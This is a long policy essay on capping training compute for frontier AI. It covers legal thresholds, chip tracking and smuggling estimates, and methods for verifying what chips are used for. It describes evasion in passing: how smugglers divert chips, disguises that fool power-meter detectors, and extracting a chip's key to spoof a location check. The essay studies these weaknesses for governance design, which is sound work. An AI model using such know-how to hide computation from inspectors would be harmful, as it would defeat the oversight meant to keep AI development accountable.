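Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus more on enforcing a cap than on its level. Their plan, which they call a Compute Pause Button, combines technical controls on chips, a system for tracing where chips go, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. The panel would lower the limit if a new model matched an older one on broad tests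 with less computation.

Under offline licensing, one of their controls, an authority gives each chip a budget of operations. The chip counts the operations it performs, and when the budget runs out, it stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. A budget of 10²¹ FLOP would last one chip about 29 days at the speed used above. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence on a physical device. To pause AI development, the authority would stop renewing licences.

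But a budget for each chip doesn't cap a training run. Ten thousand chips with 10²¹ FLOP each have 10²⁵ in total, and a developer could split a large job into parts that each stay within the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this problem and describe a proposed device in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and issues a digital receipt for the chip's work. The receipt would travel with the partial results to the next chip. At the end, an inspector could add up all the receipts, back to the random numbers from which training began, to find the total computation, which is what a cap limits.

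Nobody has built this device for large-scale use, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to need several years of research. They think developers could introduce a simpler version of licensing within a year through a software update, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Aguirre is more optimistic and says the relevant chips already contain what a first version needs. Both could be right, since a first version might stop an ordinary company but not a government determined to cheat.

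### Thresholds already in law

No law in force caps computation, but several set a compute threshold.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply before most of the Act did. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

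California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A 2023 US executive order also required reports above this threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

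| Rule | Training compute | Above the line | A model needing 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Illegal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction | Below the line |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publication and reporting duties | Below the line |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Publication and reporting duties | Below the line |
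| Aguirre's total cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | Forbidden | Legal |

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because computation gets cheaper and developers spend more on it. In 2024 no deployed model met the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 above the European threshold. A regulator with a small staff might struggle to examine them all.

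The Commission can change the European threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their companies. But Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, when tens of models were about to pass the threshold. An outdated threshold causes unnecessary paperwork. A slow agency would do more damage with a cap, because an outdated cap would forbid models that had turned out to be harmless, or permit dangerous ones.

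### What a FLOP count misses

The fullest criticism of FLOP as a measure comes from Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

Better data can replace some computation. A developer that removes duplicates and poor material from the training text can use less of it and lose little performance. Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, although it has fewer than a twentieth as many weights. However, a cap limits FLOP rather than weights, and the gap in FLOP is smaller. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND formula Falcon took about five times as much computation. The example still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the difference in weights suggests.

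A developer can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", a method known as distillation. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, explains that the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher while its own training stays under 10²⁵ FLOP. It adds that this may not help a developer avoid the AI Act, which lets regulators classify a model by other indicators too. Aguirre's rule avoids the problem by adding the teacher's training computation to the student's. But applying the rule requires knowing which model was the teacher, and a developer that secretly collected answers from a rival's chatbot would be unlikely to disclose it.

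Fine-tuning makes a model more capable and typically needs less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would still count only the main run. They argue that the known relationship between computation and performance concerns that run, that later work uses little computation by comparison, and that re-measuring every modified version would be a great burden. The AI Act and SB 53 both include later training in the total.

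Heim and Koessler's second reason has weakened since 2024. Developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A count that left this out could miss a substantial part of the computation used to train a model.

The MIRI draft's separate limit on later training addresses some of this, but unevenly. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model with 1% of its original training compute would take 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would be legal but supervised. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 1% would be 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit. The rule is therefore strictest for the most capable existing models, which is probably what its drafters would want.

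Finally, a finished model can often do better if it reasons for longer before it answers, or produces many answers and picks the best. A count of training computation doesn't include this extra work. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 100,000 tokens of private reasoning, it would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 35 seconds of one chip's time at the speed used above. That is about two billionths of the computation used to train it. Aguirre's caps do count this work, but one long answer would use a tiny share of either cap. Scher and colleagues mostly wouldn't restrict the running of existing models. They accept that governments would need more invasive controls if there were already a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe when run.

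All these gaps exist even if training methods stand still. Methods also improve, so the computation needed for a given ability falls over time.

### A filter or a ban

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments now use them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data occur in much smaller models. She would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that moves each year to catch a set percentage of new models, and would judge models on several measures together. A percentage would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would catch the same share of models whether none or most of them were dangerous.

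Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds also give developers one more reason to find ways of using less computation, and thresholds don't measure those efficiency gains. That is true, but the cost of computation already gives developers a strong reason to use less. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10²⁶ run costs about $70 million. They add that a developer who cuts computation without a better method gets a weaker model.

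Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's evidence. They argue that a model trained with more computation tends to predict more accurately, that a more accurate model tends to be more capable, and that a more capable model tends to pose more risk. Each connection is imperfect, so computation is a very crude guide to risk, and they defend it only as a first filter. A regulator can measure computation cheaply and early, use it to set aside the great majority of models, and then test the few that remain. The developer's obligations should generally depend on the test results, not the FLOP count. Hooker's strongest examples do little to weaken the case for such a filter, provided that other laws cover the dangerous small models it misses.

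This defence doesn't extend to a cap, because under a cap the FLOP count also determines whether a training run is allowed. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, with stricter requirements starting at higher thresholds. The MIRI draft does the opposite, banning training at a tenth of the level at which Europe requires notification and tests. The counting method also matters more under a cap. Heim and Koessler can say that exact methods are not critical when the largest runs grow about fourfold every year, but a company facing a criminal ban would dispute even small differences in the count.

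Scher and colleagues could reply that a filter works only if someone can then test the remaining models reliably, which they think nobody can. They also consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low, because they believe everyone might die if it is too high, while a low cap would deprive people of useful systems, some of which the exemptions could restore. Anyone who shares that belief can reasonably accept a crude measure with a wide margin, but someone who thinks the danger is small or distant has little reason to ban a model because of its FLOP count and would do better with the filter.

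## Can the chips be found and counted?

Any cap on computation depends on knowing where the chips are. Future chips will be easier to track than existing ones, because a few companies make nearly all chips and could record each new one at the factory. Millions of chips are already in use around the world, and smugglers have moved some of them to places that no manufacturer's records show.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

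Advanced AI chips are made with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and only Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors inside them. ASML knows where the machines are because it ships only a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, and its engineers help to keep them running. But tracking these machines would not reveal AI chips made with older equipment. Many factories own earlier lithography machines, and Huawei's Chinese manufacturer uses them to make AI chips, though less efficiently.

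TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including most of those that Nvidia designs and sells. It knows how many silicon wafers it has processed for each customer and how many working chips they yielded, but it may not know whom the customer is buying for. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company, after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor.

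A packaging plant then mounts the chip beside stacks of fast memory. TSMC does much of this packaging too, and almost all the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The memory gives inspectors a second way to count chips. An H100 uses five stacks, so if the memory makers sold five million stacks for H100s and Nvidia declared only 900,000 chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 500,000 stacks. Breakages and spare stock would explain part of any gap, so this check would catch a large diversion but could miss a small one.

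China's own chip production is still a minor gap in such a system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Chips become much harder to follow once they leave the packaging plant. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro typically puts eight chips in a server and sells it to a cloud company or a reseller, who may sell it again. Each seller has invoices and serial numbers, but an invoice doesn't show where the server is a year later. The buyer may also be a front for somebody else. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists resale by third parties outside China as one way restricted chips still get into the country.

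Comparing customs records from both ends of a trade can reveal some chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Checking where a chip is

A register would link each chip's serial number to an owner and an address. It would contain only what owners declared, so someone would have to check it.

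The simplest check is to visit data centres and count their chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start doing this right away at known data centres, and install cameras to make sure no chips left, if governments let them in. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. But even a thorough inspection of one data centre wouldn't reveal chips in another that nobody has declared.

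Visits also take a lot of staff time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. A video tour directed by an auditor would be cheaper, but the owner could stage it or generate it with AI.

The think tank also describes a way to check a chip's location by timing signals. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, in southern China, would be about 2,500 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur and would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. Its owner can delay the reply,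 which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

The check can therefore show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, though it can't identify the building. A slow network might also prevent an honest owner from proving where a chip is. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, or try to extract its secret key and install the key in a device in Kuala Lumpur that answers in the chip's place. Extracting the key would be difficult, and if a chip stopped answering, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit.

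None of these methods shows who is using the chip. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres abroad, where a location check would find every chip in its permitted location. The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes one of the most detailed plans for tracking chips. The scenario is meant as a recommendation to governments rather than a prediction. In it, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.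 People would use the time to learn how to make such systems safe, to share the benefits, and to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

Each government would regulate its own companies while the other checked the results. Other countries with major AI programmes or a role in making chips would join later. Unlike the caps proposed by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues, Plan A would let the world's stock of chips keep growing quickly. It would mainly restrict the search for more efficient methods. Plan A argues that a secret project could easily copy a new method but would struggle to copy a hundred thousand chips.

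Each side would also put its newest data centres where the other could disable or destroy them without starting a war, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government that broke the deal would lose the advantage it had hoped to gain. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that all these extra chips are "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed before anyone disabled them, companies could quickly use them for the research the deal had held back.

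Under Plan A, manufacturers would sell new chips only to licensed customers, who would accept audits. Governments would trace existing chips through known data centres and Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. They would find 98.5% of the world's AI compute this way according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), or about 99% according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

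The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The team puts the chance that the true figure falls within this range at 80%. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the policy competently.

A small percentage could still be a lot of hardware. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, each with the computing power of one H100. The range is then 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The team's median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000. It falls behind because about half of the 200 million, or 200 times as much computing power,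 is used for AI research in the open.

Team members report that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, important work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or has not started. He also points out that both sides would have to trust the declarations made at the start. Manufacturing records would help to check those declarations, because inspectors could subtract the declared and scrapped chips from the number ever made. But an error of only 1% in that total could be as large as the hidden stock they were looking for.

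### What smugglers have managed

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has usually refused to grant one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power.

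Epoch reached this number by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it collected allegations of diversion from indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to allow for false claims and shipments that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

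The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch's central guess was 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. For the same set of known cases, total smuggling would be eight times as large if the share were 10% as it would be at 80%.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000. The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Epoch took much of its method for estimating the market from CNAS.

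The known cases also suggest where the records failed. American prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees in a case involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, alleging that they sold servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China. In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Many of these allegations remain unproven.

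Another possible case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing processors, roughly 50,000, are in China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

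Even an on-site inspection can fail to prevent diversion if the chips are moved afterward. One broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still lists those chips as allegedly diverted.

Smugglers therefore seem to have taken about 3% of the world's computing power to China, roughly twice the upper end of Plan A's range for a covert project. The comparison is unfair to the plan in some ways, because the smugglers had several years, enforcement was patchy, and dealers in China could legally sell the chips once they arrived. If China joined an agreement, its police could close that market. But if the Chinese government itself were cheating, it could use its customs service and power stations to help hide the chips. Keeping a covert project within Plan A's range would therefore take much better enforcement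 than export controls have had so far.

Governments can also choose to let far more chips through. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200, the most powerful model it was allowed to sell there.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

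The Chip Security Act would make some of this tracking compulsory in the United States. The Commerce Department would have to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to report suspected diversion. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by early December.

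The bill would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips as evidence of where chips are. These differ greatly in strength, since a company that lies about its chips might well do so under oath. Officials could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but couldn't switch it off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans a stricter one for next year, which suggests he sees limits to tracking alone. The stricter bill would require a chip to check that it held a valid licence before it connected.

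Nvidia has strongly opposed any ability to disable its chips remotely. It says they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, since anyone who stole the means of sending the command could disable data centres in many countries at once. The objection is much weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is, although a leak could still reveal where a customer keeps its machines. Offline licensing of the kind Al Ramiah and colleagues describe falls between the two. The chip needs no connection through which an attacker could reach it, but a stolen signing key would still let someone issue false licences.

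The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

Nvidia's own products have since made the argument harder to defend. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses signal delays and server data to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery.

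This shows that location tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate, but it hasn't yet been tested against serious, large-scale evasion. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The software covers just over 100,000 processors. Even if all of them were newer B200s, they would amount to only about 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

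### What 300,000 missing chips could do

If the world has 20 million H100s and inspectors find all but 1.5% of them, 300,000 remain untracked. The 20 million figure is illustrative but realistic. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly 3% of the total, implies a world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, and that stock has grown since.

The missing chips matter more if their owners can bring them together. The table assumes, as before, that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

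| Training run | 300,000 chips together | One cluster of 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues) | 2.3 hours | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 23 hours | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 10 days | 500 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 3 months | 5,000 years |

A treaty can tolerate many missing chips if they are scattered, but very few if one government has collected them. A government that held all 300,000 could exceed the strictest cap in a few hours and the loosest in a few months. If the chips were split among 18,750 separately owned clusters of 16, no owner could exceed even the strictest cap in a reasonable time.

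Gathering the chips in one place would make them easier to find. With cooling and other equipment, 300,000 H100s would draw roughly 400 megawatts, about as much as a few hundred thousand homes. A site that size needs large power lines or its own power station, and satellites can detect the construction and the waste heat. A government could divide the chips among a dozen smaller sites, but each would still need more than 30 megawatts, and fast connections between the sites would be expensive. A cluster of 16 chips needs only about 20 kilowatts, which few people would notice in a commercial building.

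The danger from a covert project also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A, a covert project with 300,000 chips would probably stay behind legal projects with many times more. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would have no legal rivals of that size and might produce the most capable model in the world, so this stricter cap needs much better tracking.

Growth in the stock of chips also affects how long the older ones remain a problem. If the stock did reach 200 million by 2029, as in Plan A's scenario, chips sold before 2026 would make up only about a tenth of it, and manufacturers could have registered the rest from the start. If governments instead stopped production, the old chips would remain nearly all of the world's stock until they wore out, and inspectors would have to find them one data centre at a time.

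## Can inspectors tell what a chip is being used for?

Suppose inspectors have found and registered every chip in a large data centre. The owner says the chips are running an existing model to answer customers' questions. The inspectors can't confirm this by looking, because the chips would look the same if they were training a new model or simulating the weather. An agreement that forbids large training runs but lets people keep using existing models requires inspectors to tell these jobs apart.

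Inspectors could tell what a chip is being used for by reading everything on the machines, but few owners would agree to that. The weights of a frontier model are expensive to produce and could be copied onto a few disks, the prompts contain customers' secrets, and the inspectors may work for a rival government. The two sides also have equal reason to distrust each other's tools, whether software the owner supplies or a device the inspectors want to plug in.

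Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, used published research and 18 expert interviews to survey ways of checking what chips are being used for. Their RAND working paper has not had formal peer review. At a known data centre, they say, inspectors must confirm both that the declared work is what the owner says it is and that no other work is being done. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but expect that determined cheats could get past the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress.

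The survey covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it is more relevant to a loose cap than a strict one. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips running for two months would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap in the MIRI draft. A government could therefore break that cap with a project smaller than any the survey considers.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

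The owner keeps a log of every job, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals. It gives the inspectors a hash of each item, which is a short string of characters computed from that item. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash. The inspectors can therefore detect whether the owner later shows them an altered log, even though they haven't read the original.

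Inspectors later pick part of the log at random, such as one hour of a training run. A small cluster guarded by both sides loads the weights saved at the start of that hour, repeats the training on the logged data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. To check inference, it reruns some prompts and compares the answers with the original ones. The inspectors learn whether the results matched, while the weights and data stay inside the guarded cluster.

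Inspectors need only a fairly small sample, as they do when counting chips. If an owner has falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one, whether the log contains a million records or a trillion.

A rerun may not exactly match the original computation, even if the original was reported honestly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add them can vary. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from the left, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. Over billions of additions, such differences can change a word in an AI model's answer. Inspectors must either tolerate small mismatches, which makes the check less strict, or require the chips to calculate in a fixed order, which can slow them down.

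Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place. To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors have to compare the log with the total work the chips could have done. In 30 days, 10,000 chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the log accounted for 90% of that, the remaining tenth would equal the MIRI draft's cap, but it might also be idle time, since chips often wait for data. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes estimating how much of a cluster's capacity a given job can use. Nobody has yet built the guarded clusters the method needs.

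### Watching the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables between a data centre and the outside world, because a secret training run is of little use if nobody can get the results out of the building. A device would hash everything passing through those cables and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stored the data itself. When the inspectors chose a hash to check, the owner would deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which would test whether the declared work would have produced it.

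Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre leading to the inspectors, so the owner can read an exact copy of what the inspectors receive and confirm that it contains only hashes. The design is meant for existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

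The device would not stop hidden work inside the data centre, and it depends on guards or cameras to ensure no other connection exists. Cankaya and colleagues also leave replaying the work to other researchers.

Taps could instead go on the cables between chips, where training and inference traffic differ greatly. At the end of each training step, groups of chips combine their proposed adjustments, one for every weight. For the 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per adjustment, these total 140 gigabytes. A 500-token letter to a landlord would leave the data centre as about 100 kilobytes, even with the 200 bytes of packaging per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume. Equipment that limited traffic between groups of chips could therefore allow inference while making large training runs very slow.

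Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some of these taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed.

### Measuring electricity

Training also makes power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. A power meter can detect this pattern without revealing the code, the data or the weights.

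*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one Nvidia H200. A probe recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip idled, trained a small language model and ran it. Kimpson then gave a detector recordings of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson tried to disguise. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training that interrupted declared inference, typically within three seconds.

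Earlier tests in 2026 took the opposite approach and taught a detector what training looks like. Kimpson reports that one, by Gargiulo and Kulp, identified training with 97% accuracy, and another, by Rahman and Tajdari, reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, with the second catching as little as 43%. Kimpson's method avoids having to anticipate every disguise, but it depends on complete and uncorrupted recordings of permitted work. Incomplete recordings cause almost constant alarms, which show inspectors that something is wrong, but corrupt recordings can cause the detector to miss training without any warning.

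The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them by responding only when thousands of chips raise alarms at once, as should happen during a large training run, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an owner who studies it and adapts to it.

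A single power meter for a whole building would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that two readings a second should be enough to detect training. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise tested, it caught at least 87% of runs over a full day, and in small-scale training that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed, or worse. Power meters are a promising additional check, but all the power data came from a simulation, and a real data centre may be much messier. Other equipment whose power use had a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

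### Security features and cryptographic proofs

The chip is in the best position to record what it does. Many chips can already block software that lacks a valid digital signature, a feature called secure boot. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets a chip shield data while processing it and sign a statement identifying the software it is running. Inspectors could use these statements to confirm that only approved software had run, without seeing the customer's data or the model's weights.

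Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Cloud customers already rely on some of these features for ordinary security, but the features would have to be much more secure under a treaty, because the owner of the chips might be a government with years to look for a flaw. Rival governments would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and co-authors, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Software updates can't fix a fault in the circuit, so governments might have to replace chips already in use.

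Designers could also build licensing into the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that checks each licence against a key built permanently into its circuits, so changing the software can't replace the key. This alone wouldn't show what a licensed chip was doing.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer might publish hashes of its starting weights, training data and final weights, then prove that the stated training method produces those final weights from the starting weights and data. Inspectors could check the proof without rerunning the training or seeing the weights or data. But with present methods, producing such a proof takes many times more computation than the training itself, so it is far from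 practical for a frontier training run. The proof also would not reveal other runs that the developer did not declare.

### Inspectors and staff

Most proposals still rely on inspectors visiting in person. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include cryptographic proofs of training. Inspectors can check how the chips are connected, look for undeclared cables, install meters and seal cabinets, but they can't see the calculations themselves. Several of the technical checks would be worthless without these inspections.

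Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off, which requires almost no new technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort if governments don't trust any method of monitoring working chips. The alternative would be to show the other side everything the chips are running. Switching chips off protects the owner's secrets better, but nobody could use them even for inference, and the agreement would become much more expensive to keep.

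Staff can reveal uses of chips that technical checks miss. A frontier training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and some of them would know if the declared work was false. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to introduce, with staff reporting privately and only about breaches of the agreement. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions, as they have done in other fields. Both methods can keep the owner's code and data secret if the rules limit what staff may disclose.

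Neither method has a known success rate. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 know. These figures assume that people decide independently. A government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could greatly reduce the chance, so a reporting programme would need a way to protect people from their own state. Staff reports are probably more useful against companies, whose employees can leave and hire lawyers.

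IAPS lists checks on how customers use chips among the export-control measures that officials could introduce in about a year. Exporters or accredited auditors could carry out some of them. A treaty between rivals needs more reliable checks, because a missed violation would usually be more serious than under export controls. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* identifies no prototype strong enough to confine chips to inference, and calls it an open question whether anyone could introduce such checks quickly. By mid-2026 nobody had demonstrated the reliability a treaty would need, and the electricity tests published that autumn involved one chip and a simulated data centre.

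### Chips that can't practically train

Governments could avoid much of this problem by changing the chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years in the training of frontier models. They include the philosopher Wesley Holliday, the statistician William Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Under their proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing chatbots, and inspectors would eventually have far fewer training-capable chips to watch.

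Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so a designer can't prevent training by leaving out the arithmetic it uses. Unlike inference, though, training requires a chip to keep intermediate results, work backwards through the model to calculate adjustments, and write new weights into memory. A restriction on training therefore has to affect how the chip moves and stores numbers.

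Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Designers could also make it run only approved models. The most restrictive version is a model-specific chip, which has one model's weights built into its circuits, so its owner can't train that model further on the chip.

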